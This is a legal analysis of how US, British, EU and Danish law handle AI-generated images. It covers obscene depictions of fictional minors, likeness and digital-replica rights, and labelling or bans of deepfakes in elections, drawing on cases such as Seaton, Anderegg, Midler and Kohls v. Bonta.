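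Section 1466A of the federal criminal code applies to any obscene "visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting" that shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The minor doesn't have to exist. Distributing or receiving such an image, even a drawing, carries the same prison terms as distributing or receiving an image of a real child, but producing one carries a lower sentence than producing an image with a real child.

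Section 1466A also has an alternative version that covers depictions of listed sexual acts that lack serious value, without requiring them to meet the full obscenity test. That version is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge because it uses only one of the three parts of *Miller*. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal trial court in Iowa held it unconstitutional.

### A conviction for anime images

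The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025) shows that section 1466A applies regardless of how realistic an image is. Officers found three anime images on Seaton's computer, and a jury convicted him of receiving obscene representations of child sexual abuse. The jury also convicted him of possessing CSAM, based on separate evidence.

Seaton argued that the anime conviction violated the First Amendment because the images did not depict real children. The appeals court disagreed because the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. *Ashcroft* did not support his argument because the law in that case did not require obscenity. The court also held that a reasonable jury could find that the images met all three parts of the *Miller* test. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels of the court, but it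 follows a published decision from 2019.

Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, argued in their March 2026 petition to the Supreme Court that section 1466A should require "a real or nearly real child". They pointed out that the pictures were obviously cartoons that nobody could have mistaken for images of a real person.

That argument would be strong if the conviction depended on *Ferber*, but it depended on *Miller*, which has never required a victim. The lawyers raise a more troubling point for the government when they observe in the petition that most judges and juries would find the vast majority of this material obscene. If so, the obscenity requirement excludes very little, and section 1466A is in practice close to a flat ban on a subject.

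The government apparently saw little risk in the petition. The Solicitor General's *Waiver* (2026), dated 27 March, gave up the government's right to respond unless the Court requested a response. The Court seldom takes a case without requesting one. The petition had not produced new guidance by August, when two judges on another appeals court asked for some.

### Possession at home

Those Seventh Circuit judges were hearing a case about AI-generated images. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene, photorealistic images of minors and sent some of them to a minor on Instagram. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under sixteen. The government concedes that the images do not depict an actual child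 and cannot be linked to one.

The appeal concerned only the possession charge. On 25 August 2026, Judge Lee (2026), writing for a unanimous panel in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, upheld the dismissal of that charge. The court held that section 1466A is unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg's alleged possession of the images in his own home. It did not strike down the section as a whole, and the other three charges stand.

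The holding rests on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). After police found obscene films in a man's house, the Supreme Court ruled that a state may ban obscenity but may not punish someone merely for possessing it at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court refused to extend this protection to CSAM because Ohio was trying to protect the children in the images and destroy the market for them. The Seventh Circuit therefore had to decide whether to treat obscene images of invented children like ordinary obscenity or like records of abuse.

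The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet, so his case involved interstate commerce. The court replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscenity involving adults, but the court read the decision as depending on where the material was kept, not on what it showed.

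The government's remaining reasons for treating the images like CSAM were essentially the ones it had lost with in *Ashcroft*. In that case, the Supreme Court said that a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse might justify a ban. According to the Seventh Circuit, the government had merely restated its old arguments. The judges had misgivings about applying a 2002 precedent to today's generators, but they considered themselves bound by it. The images' photorealism did not affect the outcome, and crude cartoons should have received the same protection.

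The right is narrow and rather strange. Section 1466A makes it a crime to make or receive an obscene image, so a person may keep at home something that they could hardly have obtained legally. Prosecutors can often charge the making or the receipt instead, as they did with Seaton. The right also applies only in the home. NAAG describes *United States v. Yener*, a Florida case from January 2026, in which officers found a phone containing AI-generated images on a man at a diner. The trial court adopted the reasoning of the trial court in Anderegg's case but refused to treat the phone as a home.

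Lee also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, asking for Supreme Court guidance "if an appropriate case should arise". The concurrence, included in law.co's full text of *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), cites evidence that synthetic images are straining investigators and making real victims harder to identify. NAAG reports that the US clearing house for such tips received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025, of which more than 182,000 were actionable.

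*Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* (Lyons, 2026) argues that the *Ashcroft* court could not have imagined AI-generated material on this scale and that its reasoning should be reconsidered. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026), written in November, says the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. The government's ordinary deadline for seeking review of the lower court's decision was 23 November, although the Court can extend it.

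### Photographs and drawings in British law

UK law has no equivalent of *Stanley*, and Parliament has used realism mainly to decide which offence applies. The rules below are for England and Wales.

The Protection of Children Act 1978 criminalises making or distributing an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image, made by computer or otherwise, that "appears to be a photograph". If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the image as showing a child, even if the person has some adult features or does not exist. Possession is a separate crime. There is no general defence that no real child was used, so the law treats an AI-generated image that looks like a photograph much like a genuine one.

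The courts have taken the words "appears to be a photograph" quite literally. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the High Court held that an image made by taping together parts of two photographs was not a pseudo-photograph because it was obviously two pieces, although a photocopy of it might have counted as one.

Since 2008 the Act has also counted a tracing, or another image derived from a photograph, as a photograph, even if it doesn't look like one. A line drawing traced from a picture of a real child can therefore fall under the stricter law because of how it was made.

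Other drawings, cartoons and computer images come under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it a crime to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, including an imaginary one. The image must be pornographic, show sexual content listed in the Act, and be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". The offence excludes photographs and pseudo-photographs because the 1978 Act already covers them. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with five for possessing an indecent photograph and ten for making one.

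A photo-like image only has to be indecent to be illegal, while a drawing has to meet several conditions and carries a lower penalty. A realism classifier could help sort images between these offences, but a low score would not make an image legal.

The law on extreme pornography, which mostly concerns adults, does require realism. The Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it a crime to possess pornographic images that portray certain violent or otherwise unlawful acts "in an explicit and realistic way". The people or animals shown must also look real to a reasonable person. This excludes cartoons, however extreme, but can include a convincing fake or a staged performance. The Act provides a defence if the acts were consensual or simulated in the ways it specifies, but only for someone who took part in them.

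| Rule | Must the image look real? | Must a real child be involved? |
|---|---|---|
| **US, CSAM under *Ferber*** | No | Yes |
| **US, "indistinguishable" images** | Yes | No, but the defendant can escape by proving that no actual minor was used |
| **US, identifiable minors** | No express test | Yes, the child must be recognisable |
| **US, obscene images (section 1466A)** | No | No |
| **England and Wales, pseudo-photographs** | Yes, like a photograph | No |
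| **England and Wales, prohibited images** | No | No |
| **England and Wales, extreme pornography** | Yes | No, the rule is mostly about adults |

### Which rationales depend on realism?

Difficulty of proof is the rationale that depends most on realism. If nobody can tell a generated image from a record of abuse, defendants can claim that genuine images are fake, and investigators may waste time looking for children who don't exist. Cartoons cause neither problem, so this rationale supports a threshold at the point where an ordinary viewer, or perhaps a forensic expert, can no longer tell generated images from real ones.

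At least thirty US states had amended their laws to cover AI-generated material by July 2026, according to NAAG, and some of those laws set a realism threshold. Alabama and Arkansas require an image to be "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor. California's wording, "what appears to be a person under 18", is looser and closer to the phrase the Supreme Court struck down in *Ashcroft*. A state law that covers images made without any real child is likely to face a challenge under that decision unless it also requires the images to be obscene.

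A law meant to protect real victims has reason to consider an image's origin and whether a child is identifiable, but not how realistic the image looks. Putting a child's face into a sexual image wrongs that child even if the editing is clumsy. A realism threshold could even work against this aim, because offenders could alter genuine images to look computer-generated, which was already a concern for the Senate committee in 2003.

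AI has also created a less direct link to real victims. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, by the child protection group PACT, points out that image generators learn from existing pictures. In the concurrence reproduced by law.co, Lee cites a finding that a major training dataset contained hundreds of CSAM images, and suggests that generators could create new demand for such material as training data. Such demand would undercut the Court's 2002 assumption that virtual images replace real ones.

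If this argument succeeds, it applies to a model's cartoons as well as its photorealistic images, because the harm lies in the training. But it would require evidence about the particular model, and the concurrence accepts that the record in Anderegg's case contained too little to settle the question. Legislators can also regulate the models directly. Texas has made it a crime to use a child's image with the intent to train AI to produce CSAM, and the EU now prohibits AI systems that generate such material.

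Normalisation is the fear that such images make abuse seem acceptable or help abusers persuade children that it is. A drawing could do this as well as a photograph, so the rationale gives little reason to exempt stylised images. It is also the rationale with the weakest evidence. When the British government proposed the offence for non-photographic images in 2007, it conceded that it knew of no specific research linking such images to offences against children. A US court would probably require stronger evidence before allowing a ban on material that is not obscene.

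Protecting fiction is a reason for restraint, but a realism threshold is an unreliable way to do it, although people often assume otherwise because cartoons and paintings are more obviously fictional than photographs. A feature film with live actors looks entirely real and may still be serious art, and a drawing can be worthless. The value part of the *Miller* test addresses this more directly, but it leaves artists unsure what a jury will decide. Exempting all stylised images would be more predictable, but Seaton would then have been acquitted on the anime charge, which Congress plainly didn't want.

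## When does resemblance to a person count as use of their likeness?

Under older US law, using a person's likeness or identity doesn't require a realistic copy of them. It can be enough that the public recognises who is meant. Legislators responding to AI have mostly targeted only digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made versions of a real person's appearance or voice. The older law still applies, so an unrealistic image can lead to a lawsuit, especially if it helps to sell something.

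### A backing singer and a robot

In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, and her agent refused. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers, Ula Hedwig, and told her to sound as much like Midler's recording as she could. The agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture.

Midler sued, and in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) a federal appeals court let her case go ahead. The court read "likeness" in California's right of publicity statute to mean a visual image and not a voice. The statute also protects a person's "voice", but that didn't help Midler because the voice was Hedwig's. Bariach and colleagues cite the decision for its reading of "likeness", but the court also held that, under the state's judge-made law, an advertiser commits a wrong by deliberately imitating a famous singer's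 distinctive voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

The same court went further in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside a board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The court held that the robot was not a "likeness" of Vanna White, the show's hostess, under the statute, but that a jury could still find that Samsung had used her identity, which judge-made law also protects. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, and many women have blonde hair and wear gowns, so viewers needed the game board to know that Samsung meant her.

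Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the court to rehear the case, objected that it had become unlawful for advertisers merely to "remind the public of a celebrity". He had a point, because almost any joke about a famous person reminds people of that person. The decision is easier to defend if it applies only to advertising, which the First Amendment protects less than art or commentary.

### The transformative use test

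Courts need another way to limit the right when a likeness appears in a work of art or entertainment. California's Supreme Court supplied one in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). The company that owned the Three Stooges' publicity rights had sued the artist Gary Saderup for selling prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of them.

Under the court's test, the artist must transform the likeness into something new. The First Amendment protects a work if the likeness is one of the raw materials for an original creation, but not if the depiction is "the very sum and substance" of the work. In close cases, courts can also consider whether the work's market value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his portrait was skilful but literal. The court thought that Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits might be protected because he used distortion and context to comment on celebrity.

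This is not a photorealism test, since a charcoal drawing doesn't look like a photograph. What counted against Saderup was fidelity to his subjects.

*Winter v. DC Comics* (2003) shows that a work can depict identifiable people without infringing their rights if it transforms their likenesses enough. The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, both known for their long white hair, sued over a comic featuring the villainous brothers Johnny and Edgar Autumn, who had pale faces, long white hair and the lower bodies of giant worms. The Winters were clearly identifiable, but the publisher won because the court considered the characters fanciful creations and thought that fans who wanted pictures of the musicians would find the drawings a poor substitute.

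In 2013, two federal appeals courts applied the same test and rejected Electronic Arts' First Amendment defence of its college football games, in *Hart v. Electronic Arts* and the *Keller* litigation. Ryan Hart and Sam Keller were college quarterbacks whose avatars had the right height, weight, jersey number and home state, but not their names. The games showed them playing college football, which they were known for, in stadiums like the real ones. Users could edit the avatars, but the courts didn't think this transformed the players' likenesses.

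In each case the majority focused on the avatar, and a judge dissented, arguing that the court should have considered the game as a whole, including everything its designers had invented. Anyone writing a realism rule faces the same choice between testing the whole image and testing only the person in it.

The players' avatars were lifelike for their time, but nobody would have mistaken a 2005 video game for a television broadcast. A rule that covered only copies that could pass for recordings might well have excluded the avatars.

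### US statutes on digital replicas

Most of the newer laws and proposals do have such a limit, although they express it differently.

| | Whom it protects | Key phrase | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tennessee, ELVIS Act** | Everyone, living or dead | A voice "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual" | In force since July 2024 |
| **California, two replica laws** | Performers signing contracts; dead celebrities | "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" | In force since January 2025 |
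| **New York, dead performers** | Performers, after death | In the 2020 text, "so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe" it is the performer | In force since 2021; amended in December 2025 to require heirs' consent |
| **New York, contracts** | People signing contracts for performances | "a layperson would not be able to readily distinguish" it from the real person | In force since January 2025 |
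| **US Copyright Office report** | Everyone | "realistically but falsely depict an individual" | A recommendation from July 2024 |
| **NO FAKES bill** | Everyone | "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" | Not yet law |

Tennessee's ELVIS Act is the exception because its definition of a voice expressly includes a simulation. Midler could have sued under the Act without relying on judge-made law. The simulation doesn't have to be good as long as people can tell whose voice it is. The Act also applies to anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation.

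California's two laws are narrower. One makes a contract term unenforceable if it lets a studio use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, unless the contract describes the intended uses reasonably specifically or the performer had a lawyer or union involved. The other requires consent from whoever holds a dead celebrity's rights before anyone uses a replica of that celebrity in a film or sound recording. California still protects living people from unauthorised replicas mainly through its older law.

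The NO FAKES bill would create a national right. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced it on 18 June 2026, in amended form according to LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). Congress had still not passed it on 21 November, when the head of the talent agency CAA published an essay urging it to do so (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The bill would make both individuals and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026) and would require platforms to remove such replicas (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

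As with sexual deepfakes, the wording matters most when a replica is labeled, because a cloned voice can be "highly realistic" even if the label keeps a reasonable observer from believing it is real. New York's 2020 law let a producer avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer, but the 2025 amendment required consent instead.

None of the realism phrases would cover Samsung's robot or Saderup's drawing. Hedwig's singing was the most convincing imitation of them all, but the typical replica definition would also exclude it because a human produced it, so Midler would still need the older law.

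### Denmark and the likelihood of confusion

Denmark's planned law is often described as giving people copyright in their own faces. The Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark notified to the EU in 2025, would require consent to publish realistic imitations of a person's appearance, voice and movements. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death.

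Under the ministry's comments on the draft, an imitation is "realistic" only if it creates a "likelihood of confusion" with the person. A drawn or painted portrait would not qualify, however good the resemblance. Discreet fangs or elf ears might not make an imitation unrealistic, but neon green skin and pink eyes might. The comments also exclude imitations set in a recognisable fantasy world, so the dragon in the earlier bribery example could matter after all, although one dragon in an otherwise ordinary office probably isn't enough to make the setting a fantasy world.

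A clear label makes confusion less likely and may exempt the imitation from the rule. On this point, the Danish draft is closer to New York's 2020 law than to California's.

Denmark's draft deepfake law has not yet become law. It was due to take effect in July 2026, but in February the European Commission asked Denmark to revise it, partly because of the liability it could place on platforms (Preiss, *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law*, 2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October and hopes it will take effect at the new year (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026). The bill may differ from the draft in its details.

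Stampe told reporters that somebody had turned a photo she took of herself into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found this deeply intrusive, even if the video said "satire" at the end or came from a satirical page. Under the draft's confusion test, her complaint might fail because of that label or source. The test protects people from having imitations mistaken for them, but that was only part of what upset her.

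### A stranger who looks like someone

If a law judged likeness by appearance alone, almost no realistic face would be safe to publish. Suppose a dentist generates a photorealistic picture of a smiling patient for a poster, and the invented patient looks just like a man who lives nearby. If only one person in a million looks enough like that face to confuse their friends, about 8,000 people in the world could complain that the poster uses their likeness.

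US law has mostly avoided this result by requiring that the defendant used the particular person's identity. In *Hooker v. Columbia Pictures* (1982), a woodcarver named T. J. Hooker sued over a television series about a policeman of the same name. He lost because nothing suggested that the producers had traded on his identity. The dentist could make the same argument about the neighbour's face.

A resemblance is more likely to count as use of a person's likeness if the image was based on that person. In *Newcombe v. Adolf Coors* (1998), a beer advert included a drawing of an unnamed baseball pitcher with no clear facial features. The artist had based it on an old newspaper photograph of Don Newcombe, and the drawing kept his distinctive stance. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find that the drawing used his likeness.

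Image generators can produce either kind of resemblance. Models can reproduce particular people, but Bariach and colleagues explain that a model trained on many different people often blends them into average or indistinct faces. If the face on the dentist's poster is nearly a copy of a photograph in the training data, the resemblance is not a coincidence, but the dentist can't know that. The neighbour would also have trouble proving it, because normally only the developer can search the data. How close the match must be is partly a technical question about face matching.

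Knowledge and intent therefore do much of the work:

- **California's older law.** The statute applies to someone who "knowingly" uses a likeness for advertising or on products. Under judge-made law, an honest mistake is generally no defence, but the plaintiff still has to show that the defendant used their identity.
- **Tennessee.** Someone who publishes a voice or likeness is liable if they know that the person did not authorise the use.
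- **The Copyright Office's proposal.** The publisher would need actual knowledge that the material is a replica of a particular person, and that it is unauthorised.
- **The NO FAKES bill.** A platform's liability depends on knowing that the person depicted did not authorise the replica, according to Piracy Monitor.
- **The laws on dead performers.** California and New York don't expressly require knowledge, but a producer who puts a dead film star in a new film has rarely done so by accident.
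- **The Danish draft.** It has no intent requirement, and the publisher has to prove consent.

The dentist has a good defence under the first four until the neighbour complains. After that, the dentist knows about the resemblance but can still say that the picture isn't *of* the neighbour. The phrase "readily identifiable" does not settle this, because everyone on the street would readily identify the neighbour. The Copyright Office's wording is better for innocent publishers because it requires knowledge of whom the replica depicts.

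In Denmark, the neighbour's best argument is that the rule also covers unintentional publication. The dentist would reply that a picture is an "imitation" only if it imitates someone. The draft's comments do not resolve this, but the consequences would be fairly mild if the dentist lost, since breaching the general rule would not be a crime. The poster would probably have to come down, which seems reasonable even if nobody did anything wrong.

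Evidence of intent can also make a claim strong even when the resemblance is weak. Bariach and colleagues discuss lawsuits by Ariana Grande and Kim Kardashian over human models who looked like them, and an Israeli case about a coffee advert with an actor resembling George Clooney. The Israeli court found no infringement, partly because the advert ridiculed a competitor's campaign.

Scarlett Johansson's 2024 dispute with OpenAI raised the same issue for a synthetic voice. Johansson said she had turned down the company's request to voice ChatGPT and later heard a voice, Sky, that her friends could not tell from hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it had hired another actress before approaching Johansson. The dispute resembles *Midler*, but Ford's agency told its singer to imitate Midler, whereas OpenAI said it never meant to imitate Johansson.

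### Parody, news and biography

The Tennessee and California statutes and the 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill have exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. They also allow some portrayals of a real person in documentaries or dramas. In Tennessee, the exception for portrayals does not apply if a work is intended to create, and does create, the false impression that it is an authentic recording in which the person took part. California's law on dead celebrities has a similar limit. A film-maker could therefore use AI to show a dead senator as a young man in a drama about his life, but would have a much weaker legal defence for a fake "lost interview".

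Realism therefore matters twice under California's law. An image has to look real to count as a replica, and a replica in a biographical film may lose its exception if the audience takes the film for a real recording. The second threshold makes more sense for biography, because a good biographical film is meant to resemble its subject.

The transformative use test fits biography less well. In *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), the actress Olivia de Havilland sued over a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. A California appeals court ruled for the network and wrote that a person portrayed in such a work "does not own history". It also said that the series was transformative, although Saderup and Electronic Arts had lost because their portrayals were fairly literal. One could argue that a drama comments on a life while a T-shirt only sells a person's image, but that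 distinction won't help much in deciding the next video game case.

Denmark's draft would generally permit caricature, satire, parody and criticism of the powerful, even in realistic form. This exception would not cover misinformation that poses a specific and serious danger to other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry's example is a realistic imitation of a chief of police encouraging vigilante justice. How obvious the joke is matters a good deal. In a video, it should be obvious from both the picture and the sound, because people often watch social media clips with the sound off. News organisations could reproduce an existing imitation when they need it to report on current events, but not merely as illustration.

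Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar exception in the October bill. Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and wants to leave it to the courts. Court review does little to help a satirist whose video a platform removes within hours, before any judge has seen it. Political fakes may also come under separate election laws.

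### Do replica laws protect people or industries?

Supporters of the NO FAKES bill emphasise that it would protect everyone. In *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, the lobbying firm Cogent Strategies says the bill would create the first federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and visual likeness, and notes that the right would not be limited to celebrities. But much of the lobbying has come from the entertainment business. The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards, says that it and its members spent two years advocating for the bill.

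Who can own the right to a likeness and who can sue over it are better guides to whether a law benefits ordinary people than whether record companies like it. Tennessee lets a record company with an exclusive contract sue on its artist's behalf, and the 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill had a similar provision. This helps a singer who can't afford a lawyer, but it also gives the company some control over the singer's voice. Rothman, the law professor who studies deepfakes, has long warned that people can lose control of their own identities if the law lets others acquire the rights. The Copyright Office took this risk seriously and recommended that people be able to license their likeness but not sell the right outright.

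Others object to the bill's effect on speech. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would create another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns in committee, according to Cogent Strategies, although the vote was unanimous.

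Denmark has had a similar argument about its choice of copyright law. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) points out that European law has traditionally treated voice and image as matters of personality, and that treating them as intellectual property could make them transferable and open to commercial exploitation. A question in the Danish parliament (Folketinget, 2025) cites the law professor Bernt Hugenholtz's criticism and describes an apparent paradox, since copyright normally encourages people to share and license creative work, while the bill is meant to stop people sharing imitations. Preiss reports that the European Commission also questioned whether intellectual property law was the right tool.

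The draft partly answers this criticism. It has separate rules for the general public and performers, and only the performers' rule allows collective licensing. A member of the public could withdraw consent to future publication at any time, though contract law might still make that costly. The ministry wants a clear right mainly because it would give people a legal basis for using the EU's existing procedures to have unlawful content removed from platforms (European Parliament's research service, EPRS, 2026).

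Most people need only the right to have their likeness removed. A schoolteacher has no use for a right to license her face, because nobody is offering to buy a licence. A film star may want both rights, and California's contract law suggests that performers sometimes need protection from the same studios that support stronger likeness rights against everyone else.

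## When must generated content that looks real be labelled or kept out of elections?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required professional users of AI to label realistic content that could mislead people, even if it shows nobody in particular. During election campaigns, several US states either ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates or require disclaimers on them. Federal judges have ruled against such laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. Minnesota's law still stands, but only because judges have so far turned away its challengers without deciding whether it is constitutional.

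The main aim of these laws is to keep audiences from mistaking fakes for recordings, so a label matters much more here than under the laws on sexual deepfakes.

### The EU's labelling duty

Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a "deep fake" as an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and "would falsely appear to ...". Article 50(4) requires deployers (those who use an AI system professionally) to disclose that such content is artificial.

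The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, break the definition into four criteria. Content is a deep fake only if it meets all of them:

- it closely resembles its subject, although it doesn't have to be identical;
- the subject exists, or plausibly could;
- the subject is a person, object, place, event or "entity", which here means an animal or other living thing;
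- the content could mislead somebody about whether it is authentic or truthful.

The Commission reads "existing" broadly to include any subject that could plausibly exist or have existed, because a convincing picture of a made-up person can also mislead people. So the photo-like picture of the invented mayor taking a bribe needs a label, while the cartoon of the actual mayor probably doesn't. Article 50(4) therefore has a realism threshold but no identifiability threshold.

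That reading suits the purpose of the Act, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "existing", which normally refers to things that exist. The guidelines are not binding, and a company facing a fine could reasonably ask the EU's Court of Justice for a narrower interpretation.

Photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deep fake, but the deployer must also consider the message, the setting and what the audience expects. The Commission's examples, paired here by technique, show how much these other factors matter.

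| Deep fake | Not a deep fake |
|---|---|
| A podcast's regular presenters, with cloned voices, discussing the news | Cloned voices for audiobook characters, if nobody is deceived about who is narrating |
| A film with AI-generated or digitally de-aged actors | A film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie |
| An advert that makes a product look better than it is | An advert showing a real car against an AI-generated background, if it doesn't mislead anyone about the car |
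| Two real footballers placed in front of what looks like a stadium | A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower |

Content can be a deep fake whether or not its maker meant to deceive anyone. An estate agent who uses AI to brighten the rooms in a photo of a flat, only to get a nicer picture, may have made a deep fake if buyers take the sunlight for real. Small edits, such as correcting the colours or removing a passer-by, usually don't count. But the Commission is stricter about news photographs, where substantial changes to the background can mislead readers.

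The deployer must also consider everyone likely to see the content, not just an average viewer. If the audience is likely to include children or elderly people, content that would fool them may require a label even if it wouldn't fool others. Deployers don't have to predict what strangers will do with the content later, so a company can judge a video in its staff newsletter by how its staff will understand it. But a deployer posting on the open internet can nearly always foresee that some viewers will be easily misled. The safe course is then to label almost anything photorealistic, which brings the rule closer to a photorealism test in practice than the Commission seems to intend.

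### Who has to label, and how

The AI Act's exemption for personal use leaves a large gap during elections. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the exemption covers people who post their own deepfakes on social media, unless they regularly earn money from it. A political party would have to label a fake video of a rival, but one of its supporters could post the same video in a personal capacity without a label. The "Uncle Charlie" profile that spread the clip of the mayor of Pazardzhik might well have been exempt even if the labelling duty had applied in July.

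Platforms that merely host other people's content are not deployers either, although separate EU rules may lead the largest ones to label it.

People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, no later than when they first encounter the content. A hidden watermark from the AI company is not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Deployers of satirical or artistic deepfakes must still disclose them, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter duty applies only if the work is "evidently" satirical, artistic, fictional or similar, and the Commission reads "evidently" strictly. A manipulated image that clearly mocks a politician's policies qualifies, but an image implying that a celebrity did something that never happened does not, unless it has a satirical or similar purpose. If content both informs and entertains, the ordinary duty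 applies.

### California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advert for Kamala Harris. An AI clone of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without mentioning this. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

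California's AB 2655 would have made social media platforms remove deepfakes of candidates close to an election if users reported them. Judge John Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so we can learn little from the ruling about realism thresholds. California appealed in September 2025, and the appeals court does not seem to have ruled yet.

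The other law, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed the content. It covered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" and was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered some fakes about voting machines and election officials. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer.

Mendez struck this law down too, on 29 August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but he found the law far too broad:

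- It punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one.
- Anyone who received the content could sue, whether or not it had harmed them.
- California could have tried narrower rules, such as a ban on false information about when and where to vote, or a right to sue only for candidates whom a fake had actually harmed.
- The disclaimer would often have filled the whole screen and, as Mendez put it, "would kill the joke".

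California argued that the law did not affect Kohls because parody doesn't purport to be an authentic record. But the state had already conceded that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, and Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for real footage. A realism threshold, which is supposed to leave satire alone, does so only when the satire looks or sounds fake.

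An election law with a realism threshold might still be constitutional after the decision if it avoided AB 2839's several other defects. Defamation and privacy law already help people whose reputations suffer, so Mendez was in effect pushing California towards protecting those people instead of the audience at large.

### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's law prohibited people from recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" about candidates without a disclaimer (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii (2026) held the law unconstitutional on 30 January, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The state agreed to settle in May, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the website.

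Janet Ellis, the main sponsor of Montana's law, defended it by pointing out that it required only a disclosure. The dispute was about campaign mailers from Dan Bartel, a former state senator. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* describes them as showing three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. The images were made by adding to real photographs of the candidates. Bartel's lawyers denied that they were deepfakes. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented him, reports in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* that the state's election regulator conceded the day before a hearing that the mailers were protected satire.

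In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political committee accused of breaking Montana's law against AI deepfakes in campaign ads (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Her order restricted enforcement of the law weeks before the November elections (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*).

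The EU's labelling duty would probably face similar legal problems in an American court. Its lighter rule for satire addresses the complaint about disclaimers that fill the screen, but it still requires satirists to add words they may not want.

### Minnesota's law and one video posted twice

In Minnesota it can be a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election. The fake must be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that somebody said or did what it shows. The law also requires that the person depicted did not consent and that whoever spread the fake intended to injure a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks the law can lose the nomination or the office.

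Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's post of the Harris video without any label. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided on 9 February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls had no standing to sue because a video labelled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. It held that Franson did have standing because a reasonable person could have believed the unlabelled version. There was evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had thought the video realistic.

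The realism threshold therefore applied to the post, not the file. Kohls and Franson shared the same video, but only Franson risked prosecution. An AI company that checks a video when a user generates it can't know how the video will be posted.

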